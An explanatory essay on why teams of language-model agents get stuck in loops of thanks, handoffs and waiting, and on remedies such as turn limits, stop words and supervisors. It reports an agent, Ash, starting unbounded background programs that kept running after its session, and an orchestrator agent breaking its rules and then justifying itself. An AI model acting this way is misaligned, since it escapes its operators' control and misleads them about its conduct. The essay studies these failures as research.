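When developers began connecting language models into working teams in 2023, they found that agents could complete a job and then go on thanking each other for it. Unlike two copies of a chat model talking without a task, these agents had a natural point at which to stop.

### Thanks after the work is done

In an early report, *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, and had them solve tasks without human help. In one example, an agent playing a stock trader gave instructions one at a time to an agent playing a Python programmer, which carried them out. Some pairs fell into what Li and colleagues call an infinite loop of messages, repeatedly thanking each other or saying goodbye without making progress on the task. In some cases, they write, the agents were aware that they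 were stuck but could not break out. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly identified the loop in a debate but did not end it.

The instructions required the programmer to end every solution with "Next request", which gave the turn back to the trader. Only the trader was supposed to declare the task finished, by replying with a single code word. Li and colleagues added the code word because the two agents might otherwise keep saying "thank you" or "goodbye" indefinitely. This convention uses roles to determine who ends the exchange, like the rule that a guest goes through the door first.

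Users of AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building teams of agents, had the same trouble. *Install the correct package*, an undated troubleshooting page from a successor project called AG2, describes a "gratitude loop" in which agents keep congratulating and thanking each other after finishing a task. The page attributes the loop to gpt-3.5-turbo and says that GPT-4, a stronger model, has no problem remembering instructions.

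But GPT-4 agents could get stuck too. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write feedback on scientific papers. Many papers were too long for the model to read at once, so each worker agent received one part and a leader agent questioned the workers. When the job was done, the leader sometimes thanked everyone for their feedback. The workers replied "You're welcome, Agent 0", the leader thanked them for their responses, and this continued until the agents were sending exactly the same messages. The leader's messages went to every other agent, so with ten workers each round of thanks would produce eleven messages.

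The leader could have ended this at any point by writing something without sending it to the others, which the software treated as completing the task. A GPT-4 agent may well remember an instruction to stop, according to the AutoGen notes, but still reply to a polite message when nobody has told it not to.

None of these three accounts includes a count of how often the loops occurred, but they show that developers working separately had the same problem, commonly enough that they all built something to stop it.

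### Four failures that look alike

Teams of agents can also get stuck without thanking each other. Four of these failures are easy to confuse because in each one the agents spend time without doing useful work.

| Failure | What the agents do | State of the work | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks without end | Answer each courtesy with another | Finished | One agent stops replying |
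| Mutual agreement | Approve whatever the other proposes | Unchecked | One agent objects |
| Handing a task back and forth | Pass the task to each other | Not done | One agent keeps the task |
| Waiting for each other | Leave the next step to the other | Not done | One agent acts |

Agents that agree too readily may finish on time and still do the job badly. Shekkizhar and colleagues had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations, including some medical consultations. Every agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and about 93% of the conversations ended successfully. But in 5 to 70% of the negotiations, depending on the model and the type of deal, an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. In one case, a customer agent booking a hotel room proposed a package as if it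 worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

GPT-4o judged when an agent had dropped its role, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. Agents dropped their roles at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that averaged 9.6 turns. By then a customer and a seller are often confirming the same details, so they have good reason to sound alike. Some of these cases may therefore be milder than a real change of sides.

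Agents playing doctors and patients dropped their roles much less often. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority kept both agents in their roles. Rank prevents many human contests of politeness in the same way. But the medical conversations also differed in having nothing to bargain over, so authority may not fully explain the result.

In Project Vend, an experiment Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs, an agent called Claudius ran a small, real shop. Anthropic thought Claudius had probably struggled at first because it lacked the right tools, so for the second phase Anthropic added better ones and a supervising agent, or "CEO", called Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the CEO approved Claudius's requests to give customers special deals eight times as often as it refused them.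 At night, the two agents also discussed "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude Opus 4 had done when they had no task.

Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the eight-to-one ratio does not prove that the CEO was too agreeable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the CEO may have saved little money overall. The shop became profitable, but it got the new tools at the same time as the CEO, which makes it hard to say how much the supervision contributed.

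The user report *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System* describes a system with one agent for adding numbers and another for multiplying them. When the user asked it to multiply the last answer by 2, the system kept transferring the task, and the agent that received it kept requesting another transfer. The likely cause is a mistake in how the system decides which agent is responsible, although the repeated transfers can look like people telling each other "after you".

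Waiting is harder to spot, because the agents may produce no messages. In MARG, the leader sometimes addressed a particular agent, which failed to identify itself as the recipient and stayed silent. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes write "I will..." and then do nothing, which they call flake replies. Baseball fielders have the same problem when each leaves the ball to the other, and they avoid it by shouting when they mean to catch the ball.

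In ordinary programs, computer scientists have long distinguished deadlock, where each program waits for another to act, from livelock, where the programs keep responding to each other but get nothing done. An exchange of thanks between agents resembles a livelock. One agent can end it by going silent, but its silence can create a deadlock if the other agent still needs something from it.

### A conversation that lasted nine days

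*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The researchers set up this exchange on purpose.

The agents, Ash and Flux, ran on their own virtual computers and could post on Discord, a chat service. In an earlier incident, the two had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, until an owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more. The incident gave the researchers the idea of creating a real loop, which they tried four times to do.

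1. They asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was checking, so that every check would cause a new change. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
3. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but after about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
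4. They told both agents to answer every message from the other by commenting on it and asking something further. This exchange lasted at least nine days.

The fourth instruction has the same flaw as the politeness rule taken from Leech, because it covers how to answer each message but not when to stop. The agents followed it, and they did more than exchange pleasantries, since they began with a question about how agents coordinate and went on to design a coordination protocol together. The exchange is good evidence that agents will follow an instruction with no stopping point, but weak evidence that they get stuck by themselves, because they stopped within minutes in the first and third attempts, where nobody had told them to keep replying.

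Token use was also modest. Sixty thousand tokens is roughly 45,000 words, or about 200 words an hour over nine days. The second attempt may be more worrying for anyone who runs such agents, because the programs Ash had started kept running after it finished talking. A safeguard that only counted messages would not have detected them.

### Talking past the right answer

Agents can also do harm by continuing to work on something they have already finished. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to write a mathematical game based on the Fibonacci numbers. One agent, the designer, made suggestions, and the other, the programmer, wrote the code. The researchers tested 12 pairs of freely downloadable models and let them talk for up to 10,000 rounds. They gave neither agent instructions about when to stop.

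Four pairs started with a correct program. One pair, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, kept its program to the end, repeating themselves for 7,655 rounds. The other three drifted away from theirs after 3, 21 and 69 rounds. No pair that started without a correct program found one later.

In most cases, the designer started the drift by bringing up a related topic. Its instructions asked for design suggestions and gave it no way to say that the program was fine as it was. A human designer might also invent improvements to seem useful, but would probably lose patience before suggesting sixty-nine of them.

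Only one pair, two copies of Gemma 3, closed with farewells, writing "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!" in their last few rounds, but they had never produced a correct game. Agents can therefore close a conversation in the right words without finishing the task. The DeepSeek pair had finished theirs but never closed the conversation.

The study used a single task, and most of the models were small, so stronger models might do better. Basu and colleagues ran each pair twice and saw no substantial difference between the runs.

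### Counting turns

A limit on the number of messages is the simplest way to end any of these exchanges, and it works whatever the agents write. CAMEL stopped each conversation after 40 messages. AutoGen and AG2 offer several such limits, including one on how many times an agent may reply without a human taking part.

Long conversations take a lot of computation because an agent normally rereads the whole exchange before each new message. In a conversation of n messages, the agents read n(n − 1)/2 messages in total, counting repeats. That is 78 for 13 messages and 780 for 40, so if all messages are equally long, a conversation about three times as long takes ten times as much reading. Li and colleagues give this quadratic growth as a reason for their limit.

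Choosing the maximum number of rounds is hard. In the Fibonacci study, a limit of three rounds would have preserved all four correct programs, while a limit of 100 would have preserved only one. But three rounds would be far too few for a job that needs twenty corrections. A limit also applies whether or not the job is finished, so the software may cut off an agent in the middle of its answer.

Zheng Xuan's fixed number of refusals was also a turn limit, but the host and guest both knew it and could plan for it. CAMEL's instructions to its agents didn't mention the 40-message limit. In this respect, the limit was more like the researchers' interruption of pairs of strangers after 45 minutes. An agent that knew it had two messages left could at least use them to hand over its results.

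### Stop words

A stop word lets the agents decide when to end the conversation. When one of them writes the agreed word, the software ends it. The workaround in AG2's notes tells agents not to show appreciation, and to write "TERMINATE" if anyone says "Thank you" or "You're welcome", so that thanks end the conversation instead of prompting a reply.

According to the notes, this works around 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases the model omits the word. These failures can be expensive. Suppose a task takes 12 messages and the stop word comes in the thirteenth. If one conversation in ten misses it and runs on to a limit of 40 messages, those conversations account for slightly more than half of all the text the models read. Developers therefore combine the two devices. *How to Stop AI Agent Infinite Loops*, a tip on Google's developer forum, instructs the agent to stop itself if its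 last two turns were nearly identical, and has the software cut the agent off at the third repetition if it hasn't stopped.

A stop word can also end a conversation too early. Microsoft's AutoGen documentation describes a condition that stops a team of agents when a specific piece of text appears in a message. The software matches only the text, not its meaning, so an agent that wrote "I will not say TERMINATE until the tests pass" would end the work.

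MARG used the opposite arrangement, in which the leader had to write a special header to keep the conversation going. The model sometimes left out the header, especially in longer conversations, and the software could then treat an unfinished discussion as finished. D'Arcy and colleagues added a reminder about the header every time the leader received messages. A missing signal prolongs the conversation in AutoGen but can cut it short in MARG, so a developer has to decide which mistake would do less damage.

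A stop word is like "goodbye" on a phone call, but a caller who hears "goodbye" can still answer "Hello?" and keep the conversation going. Once software has ended a conversation, an agent can't resume it unless a developer has built in a way to do so.

### Checks for repetition

D'Arcy and colleagues dealt with the thanks in MARG by checking for duplicate messages. If an agent repeated one of its earlier messages, the software added a note saying that it was a duplicate and should not be sent again. This suited the agents' loops, which usually ended in exact repetition.

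Agents can get past such a check by changing a word. In the school uniform debate between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini, the models praised each other in almost the same terms each time, and the small differences in wording would be enough to get past it. A looser check might compare the meaning of messages, but it would also stop some useful work. For example, an agent that reports every ten minutes that a long calculation is still running has good reason to repeat itself.

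*MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of agents that help people find places on a map, uses a rule closer to human practice. A simulated user ends the conversation if the agent gives no new information for two turns in a row, or if it makes a plain statement without asking a question. For example, if the agent reports that there is a Starbucks 200 metres ahead, the user says "Got it, thanks" and finishes.

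The agent's plain statement works here like the "Okay" that begins the closing of a phone call, and the user gets to thank the agent exactly once. But this part of the rule would never apply if the agent always asked whether it could help with anything else. The simulated user also treats a reply such as "Hold on" as a failure, though a person might wait for a better route.

### A supervising agent

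Another option is to have an outsider decide when the conversation is over. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, simulated scenes such as two people bargaining over a mug. After every turn, they showed the transcript to a separate language model and asked whether the conversation should continue. They also capped the conversation at twenty statements, in case that model never ended it.

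They write that there is "no obvious rule for when a conversation should end", and compare this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The comparison is loose, because developers can end a conversation without predicting whether it would end by itself. But they do need to know whether the agents have anything useful left to say. People can't always predict that either, so they check with an "Okay" before saying goodbye.

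An outside judge is like the restaurant cashier who settles a fight over the bill by taking one person's card. The judge in Manning and colleagues' system also took no part in the conversation, and the agents couldn't thank it. Seymour Cash, by contrast, spent its nights talking to the agent it was supposed to supervise.

A supervisor that has to speak to keep order may add to the noise. Code Ministry's *It turns out the hardest part of live multi-agent dev teams is ...* (2026) describes a developer's attempts to get agents in a shared channel to "shut up". The orchestrator, the agent that coordinated the others, occasionally broke the rules itself by tagging an agent that had spoken out of turn, and then justified this to the developer. Adding more rules reduced the noise but did not end it. This is one person's experience, but people have the same difficulty on email threads when someone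 replies to everyone to ask them to stop replying to everyone.

### Permission to send nothing

Every message normally makes the receiving agent run again, so developers can also give agents a reply that counts as silence. In MARG, an agent that had nothing to add could output a set phrase meaning "no response". OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, wakes each agent every half hour to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code, which the software hides from everyone else.

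Agents can then fall silent, as people do in a shared car or office. This resembles the withdrawal that Beeman called a trump card in taarof. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 could not fall silent, because the software delivered even their blank messages.

Silence is a problem when somebody needs an answer, and D'Arcy and colleagues had to deal with this in the same system that produced the endless thanks. When an agent named in the leader's message chose not to respond, the software reminded it that its name was in the message and encouraged it to answer. A teacher does much the same by repeating a pupil's name when a question to the class gets no reply.

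The Code Ministry developer suspects that agents need a different kind of channel, where they could see what the others are doing without having to react to it. People in an open-plan office similarly overhear a lot of conversation but respond to very little of it. The developer also considered hiding work from the other agents until it was ready for review. That would give them less to comment on, but it would also remove the reason for putting them in one channel.

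## Where the models' habits come from

People have offered three main explanations for why two agents thank each other. Developers can stop the behavior without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for predicting how the next model will behave.

There are three possible explanations for the models' habits. The first is that models copy the novels, scripts, emails and forum threads they learn from, in which people return thanks, deflect praise and say goodbye more than once. The second is that post-training makes models accommodating, because developers favour warm, helpful replies. The third is that the software requires a reply to every message, so a tendency too slight to notice in one reply can grow over thirty.

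| Main cause | A model before post-training | A model that may stay silent | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Trades courtesies if the text begins as a polite conversation | Stops about where people would | Behave much alike, having learned from similar text |
| Post-training | Trades few courtesies | Often keeps replying | Differ with their training |
| The set-up | Gets stuck, politely or not | Stops | All get stuck |

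More than one of these causes could be at work in the same conversation.

### How a small bias can grow

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2025). He starts with an example from image models. When someone asks a model to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the copy, and repeats this hundreds of times, the people in it gradually turn into caricatures with a different skin colour and exaggerated features. Alexander suggests that the model has a bias too slight to see in one picture, and that its effect accumulates with each copy.

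He thinks that conversations between copies of Claude work the same way. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the model filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie". Claude still answers a question about flatworm genetics normally, but when two copies talk with no task, nothing restrains their slight leaning towards the spiritual.

A small formula shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Let w be the warmth of a message, where 0 is businesslike. If each reply keeps a fraction a of that warmth and the model adds a small amount b, the reply's warmth is aw + b.

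next w = a × w + b

Between two copies, the warmth approaches b/(1 − a). With the invented values a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the first reply has a warmth of 0.1, the tenth 0.8 and the thirtieth about 1.6. The warmth levels off at 2, twenty times what the model adds by itself. If a person replaces one copy, returns 30% of the warmth and adds none, the model's replies level off at 0.1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.3), or 0.14, hardly warmer than the first. Alexander's argument therefore combines two of the explanations, because the bias comes from training and the set-up multiplies it.

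Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, told Asterisk that this account seemed about right to him. He said two copies discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the discussion, and then drift into bliss. People also thank each other when they finish a subject and are about to leave. The drift may therefore begin as an ordinary human goodbye that the software prevents from ending. If so, human text also contributes to the habit.

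His colleague Kyle Fish was more doubtful. Fish wasn't surprised that two copies would go to some extreme, but he wouldn't have guessed that it would so often be this one. The interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that a self-reinforcing tendency should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations grow quiet. The formula doesn't explain this either, since its warmth levels off but never falls. Perhaps the quiet comes from the goodbye rather than the warmth, because human closings also shrink, from sentences to "Okay" and "Bye".

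Ko and Geiping asked models for their opinions after each turn of a discussion in which neither side had a position to defend. The opinions settled at a different level for each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Flattery did spread, and models flattered more when talking with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when talking with copies of themselves. Models seem to pick up a partner's manner more readily than they exaggerate their own views.

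A chatty partner also makes a model write more, though courtesy may not be the main reason. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026), one language model played a home cook and another a cooking assistant in 18,000 simulated conversations. The assistant wrote 59 to 75% more words per recipe step for very polite cooks than for terse ones, depending on the model, but it also wrote 47 to 55% more for cooks who insulted it. In an earlier set of 30 conversations with real people, 16 of the cooks were terse, typing things like "next", which gives a model little warmth to match.

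### Why the endings differ

A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, suggests several ways that conversation alone could lead two copies of a model to spiritual bliss. In one, the copies have less to disagree about after each turn, until they reach statements such as "everything is one" that neither can contradict. A commenter argued that conversation alone can't be the explanation, because a GPT model talking to its copy had drifted towards mathematics instead.

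The objection works against a theory in which the set-up decides everything, but not against Alexander's, in which models with different biases should end in different places. Lopez-Sola and colleagues attribute the bliss to the dynamics of dialogue itself, since models from four companies reached it. But three of their seven models did not reach it under the same prompt and software, so the models themselves must also have contributed something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, mostly stayed in earlier phases.

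The forum post also discusses whether models simply like bliss. The commenter who had mentioned the GPT model favoured this idea, because Claude had described transcripts of these conversations as joyful. The post's author replied that describing a state as joyful is different from steering towards it, and that Claude's choices elsewhere favoured practical work, such as explaining how to build a cheap water filter. In Anthropic's test, most copies of Claude Opus 4 that could leave the conversation did so before reaching any bliss, which supports the author's view.

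That test is also the best evidence for the set-up as a source of these habits, along with the two models without post-training that got stuck in a list of errands. Ko and Geiping cite a simpler case, in which a single model that kept paraphrasing its own text ended up alternating between two versions. But a way to stop helps only if the model uses it. The GPT-4 agent that led a team of reviewers in MARG could have ended the exchange of thanks by not sending its next message, and it sent the message anyway.

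### One model at several stages of training

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of post-training. Bowman noted that successive versions of Claude differ in their pretraining text, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning. A better test keeps the pretraining text and the set-up fixed and changes only how far post-training has gone.

In February 2026, researchers tried this with OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish *checkpoints*, or versions saved at successive points in training. Two copies of each checkpoint talked for 30 turns, starting from five prompts that invited them to discuss whatever they liked.

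| Stage of post-training | What the copies wrote |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Lists of rules and services, with a growing chain of postscripts offering more help |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs back and forth, word for word, in all five conversations |
| Preference training | Coding tutorials, a fantasy story that kept moving, plans for a festival |
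| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, the glow of the vampire squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Calm lines about listening and waiting, in four of five conversations |

(The first two methods are the ones that taught Llama 3 some taarof. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well.)

The loops at the supervised stage were very simple contests of politeness, in which two copies of the model offered each other help that neither needed. One copy thanked the other for its "kind offer" and said it was there to assist, ten times in the same words.

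Since all these checkpoints had the same kind of pretraining, the differences between them probably come from post-training. Preference training made the conversations more varied, even though researchers generally trace flattery to it. The worst loops came earlier, when post-training had consisted only of imitating sample replies. A model trained to do little but thank people and offer help may have few other replies to give when another model does the same.

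With only five conversations per checkpoint, the rates are very uncertain. If four out of five turn calm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 96%. The released models had no single typical ending. In one conversation, two copies kept wishing each other a calm harbour and guiding stars, in slightly different words each time. The published examples all come from post-training, so they don't show how much of this the model could already do before it.

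### Politeness before and after post-training

Zhao and Hawkins (2025) give a partial answer in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In each of their scenes, someone asks for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation. The person replying has privately rated it from zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind or both. Models chose among eight replies, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing", and Zhao and Hawkins compared the models' choices with those of people in an earlier study. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that the model ranked the replies exactly as people did, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

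| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Post-training added at most 0.07, while using the large Llama instead of the small one added 0.55 before any post-training. Measured by average squared error, post-training made three of the four models slightly less like people. On this task, then, most of what the larger models learned about softening a bad review came from text alone. The task is narrow, since nobody in it has to insist or give way.

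In a second experiment, 156 people and three post-trained models wrote their own replies to the same scenes. Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the model's 66% of the time. The models hedged and kept their distance more than people did, even when the speaker had loved the performance. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training to avoid harm is responsible. They may be right, but the experiment can't show whether post-training caused the difference because it included no models from before that stage.

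The hedging also doesn't explain the endless thanks. Brown and Levinson class hedging as negative politeness, which leaves the other person free to act, so someone who overdid it would still let a guest leave. The agents' loops consist of gratitude and praise, which are positive politeness.

Post-training can push a model's outlook and its manners in opposite directions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world. Before post-training, its answers fell mostly within the human range, and afterwards it described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training a model to be kind also makes it cheerful in general, although the result comes from one pair of models and Alexander was writing about Claude.

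### When the other speaker is a person

If courtesy alone kept models stuck in contests of politeness, they should also get stuck with people. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. They scored how closely each message resembled the one before it by averaging their similarity in vocabulary, rate of small grammatical words, use of markers such as "please" and "thanks", and emotional tone.

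Between two people, the resemblance fell at first and then levelled off, while with ChatGPT it kept falling to the end. ChatGPT's messages were warmer than the users', but the users didn't grow warmer in response, as a second copy of ChatGPT might have. This fits the formula, in which warmth doesn't build up when a person returns little of it.

Softening also seemed to work differently with ChatGPT than between people. When a person hedged or apologised to another person, the next message tended to resemble theirs more (a coefficient of +0.30), but when ChatGPT did so, the user's next message tended to resemble ChatGPT's less (−0.47). Mitiaeva and Xiao take this as a sign that cooperative devices can have the opposite effect with a machine. But ChatGPT often apologises when it can't do something, and a user who hears that will naturally try something else, which could be a simpler explanation.

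They also found that users softened their messages slightly more than ChatGPT did, whereas Zhao and Hawkins found more hedging in models. The tasks probably explain the difference, because users make requests, while the models in Zhao and Hawkins's study were reviewing a performance. The human conversations also differed from the ChatGPT ones in purpose, since the people were chatting about articles they had received, while many ChatGPT users wanted a job done. All the AI conversations involved OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-4.1 Mini.

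### What the written record leaves out

Copying people would not teach a model everything they do to end a contest, because much of it is never written down, such as Anna's glance at her watch or Ben's half step towards the door. We know about Reza's outstretched hand only because a researcher was recording him. Novelists usually write that the guests said their goodbyes and then skip to the next morning, and films cut to another scene. A model can learn the words of a farewell from such sources, but they contain far fewer examples of the pauses and looks that signal its end.

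Text also leaves out most of the reasons people stop. Two people at a door get tired or cold, or remember a meeting. A model can write that it is tired, but sending a hundredth reply doesn't deprive it of sleep or make it late. In the doorway game, people who lose nothing by waiting yield more and more often, and the average length of a contest grows without limit.

Silence is hard to learn from text. When a phone call ends, its transcript ends too, and a model can learn this from the marker that developers place at the end of each document. A chat model writes a similar marker at the end of every turn, but there it means that the other side should speak. The model may therefore have learned that nothing follows the last goodbye and still have no way to reply with silence.

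Post-training probably makes this worse. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that developers typically train a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation. Sample conversations normally end with the assistant's reply, because the assistant answers every message it receives and the user then leaves, usually without a goodbye. So the assistant never practises leaving a message unanswered. When two copies talk to each other, both play the assistant, and neither plays the user who stops replying.

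### Rules that models can state but don't use

Models' training data also includes plenty of explicit advice on taking turns, yielding to elders and stopping at the third refusal, but a model won't necessarily apply these rules without being told to. Several models followed taarof far better when the prompt was in Persian, so they had learned more of the custom than their English replies suggested.

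*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) reports a clear example from a game in which two players want to spend an evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose differently, both get nothing. This is a form of the doorway game, because two outcomes work and each player prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns.

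Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 failed to match the pattern, even though it could predict the program's next move when asked. It coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

Post-training did not give GPT-4 a general habit of giving way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, it never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once, even though that player cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving only when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

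Later models varied in how well they coordinated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of the same model played a similar game repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated.

### Two copies with nothing to tell them apart

Choosing at the same moment is harder, because neither player can wait to see what the other does. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

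Copies of one model played all five philosophers, without talking. The table gives the share of games that ended in deadlock.

| Player | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Random moves did best because they made the philosophers differ, much as a cough or a half-step does at a door. Each model reasoned sensibly about the same position and so tended to reach the same answer five times. (With only 20 or 30 games per entry, GPT-5.2 can't be told apart from chance.)

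Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe Claude's trouble in the second column as a strong default towards waiting. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many games ran out of time with nobody eating. This resembles politeness, but nothing in the logs they report shows that it comes from courtesy.

They then tried to reduce deadlocks in Gemini, which had the most. One round of messages before each move barely changed the deadlock rate (87%), presumably because all the philosophers announced their plans at once. Three rounds brought the rate down to zero, as did a rule that even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left, and advice to wait a turn or two at times. Asking each philosopher to predict its neighbours' moves cut the rate to 5%. A similar remedy had helped GPT-4 take turns.

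So a single paragraph of instructions was enough to supply a convention that the model hadn't adopted by itself. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the arrangement around the model, rather than the model itself, determines the outcome. That goes a little too far, because GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under the same arrangement, and they tried these remedies only on Gemini.

Two copies of a chat model have the same training and usually the same instructions, so they are even more alike than the philosophers, who have seat numbers. Chance makes their wording differ without giving them different roles. Neither is older, more senior, the host or nearer the door, so they lack the differences that people's conventions depend on.

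The copies differ in that one of them spoke first, and each can tell from its own record which one it was. They could agree that whoever opened the conversation leaves the last goodbye unanswered, but this would work only if the software let that copy stay silent. A difference in rank also isn't enough if the agents aren't in the habit of using it. In MARG, the leader thanked its own workers endlessly.

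### How to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare one model before and after post-training, letting copies of each version talk to each other with and without the option of staying silent. Before post-training, the model needs a text to continue, such as a transcript headed with the names of two colleagues. Each copy would write one colleague's lines, and an end-of-document marker would count as leaving the conversation. Researchers should test the post-trained model with both this transcript and the usual chat format. If they used only the chat format, the two versions would differ in format as well as training.

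If copies of a model trade goodbyes even before post-training, human text is enough to start the habit, but if they do so only afterwards, post-training is the more likely source. If the goodbyes stop both before and after post-training once the copies can stay silent, the set-up was keeping them going. Testing this wouldn't need a large budget. Researchers would need about 23 conversations in each condition, compared with five in the OLMo runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in endless goodbyes from 80% to 40% of conversations.

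To test whether copies leave because they are offered an exit, researchers could give some of them a useless option instead, such as a command that changes the colour of the text. If the copies used that option just as often, their exits would be weak evidence of when they were ready to stop.

Another experiment would test Alexander's feedback explanation. A separate program could delete the thanks and praise from each message before delivering it, leaving both models and the number of turns unchanged. The conversation should stay businesslike if warmth builds up because each copy returns what it receives. If the copies become just as effusive anyway, their warmth doesn't depend on receiving thanks and praise from each other.

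Lopez-Sola and colleagues want to repeat their questionnaire at every stage of an open model's post-training, and to separate the data that teaches helpfulness from the data that teaches harmlessness. Researchers could count farewells at the same stages. They could also add a few hundred sample conversations in which the assistant receives a final "thank you" and sends nothing back, to test whether the loops happen mainly because the models lack examples of how to stop.
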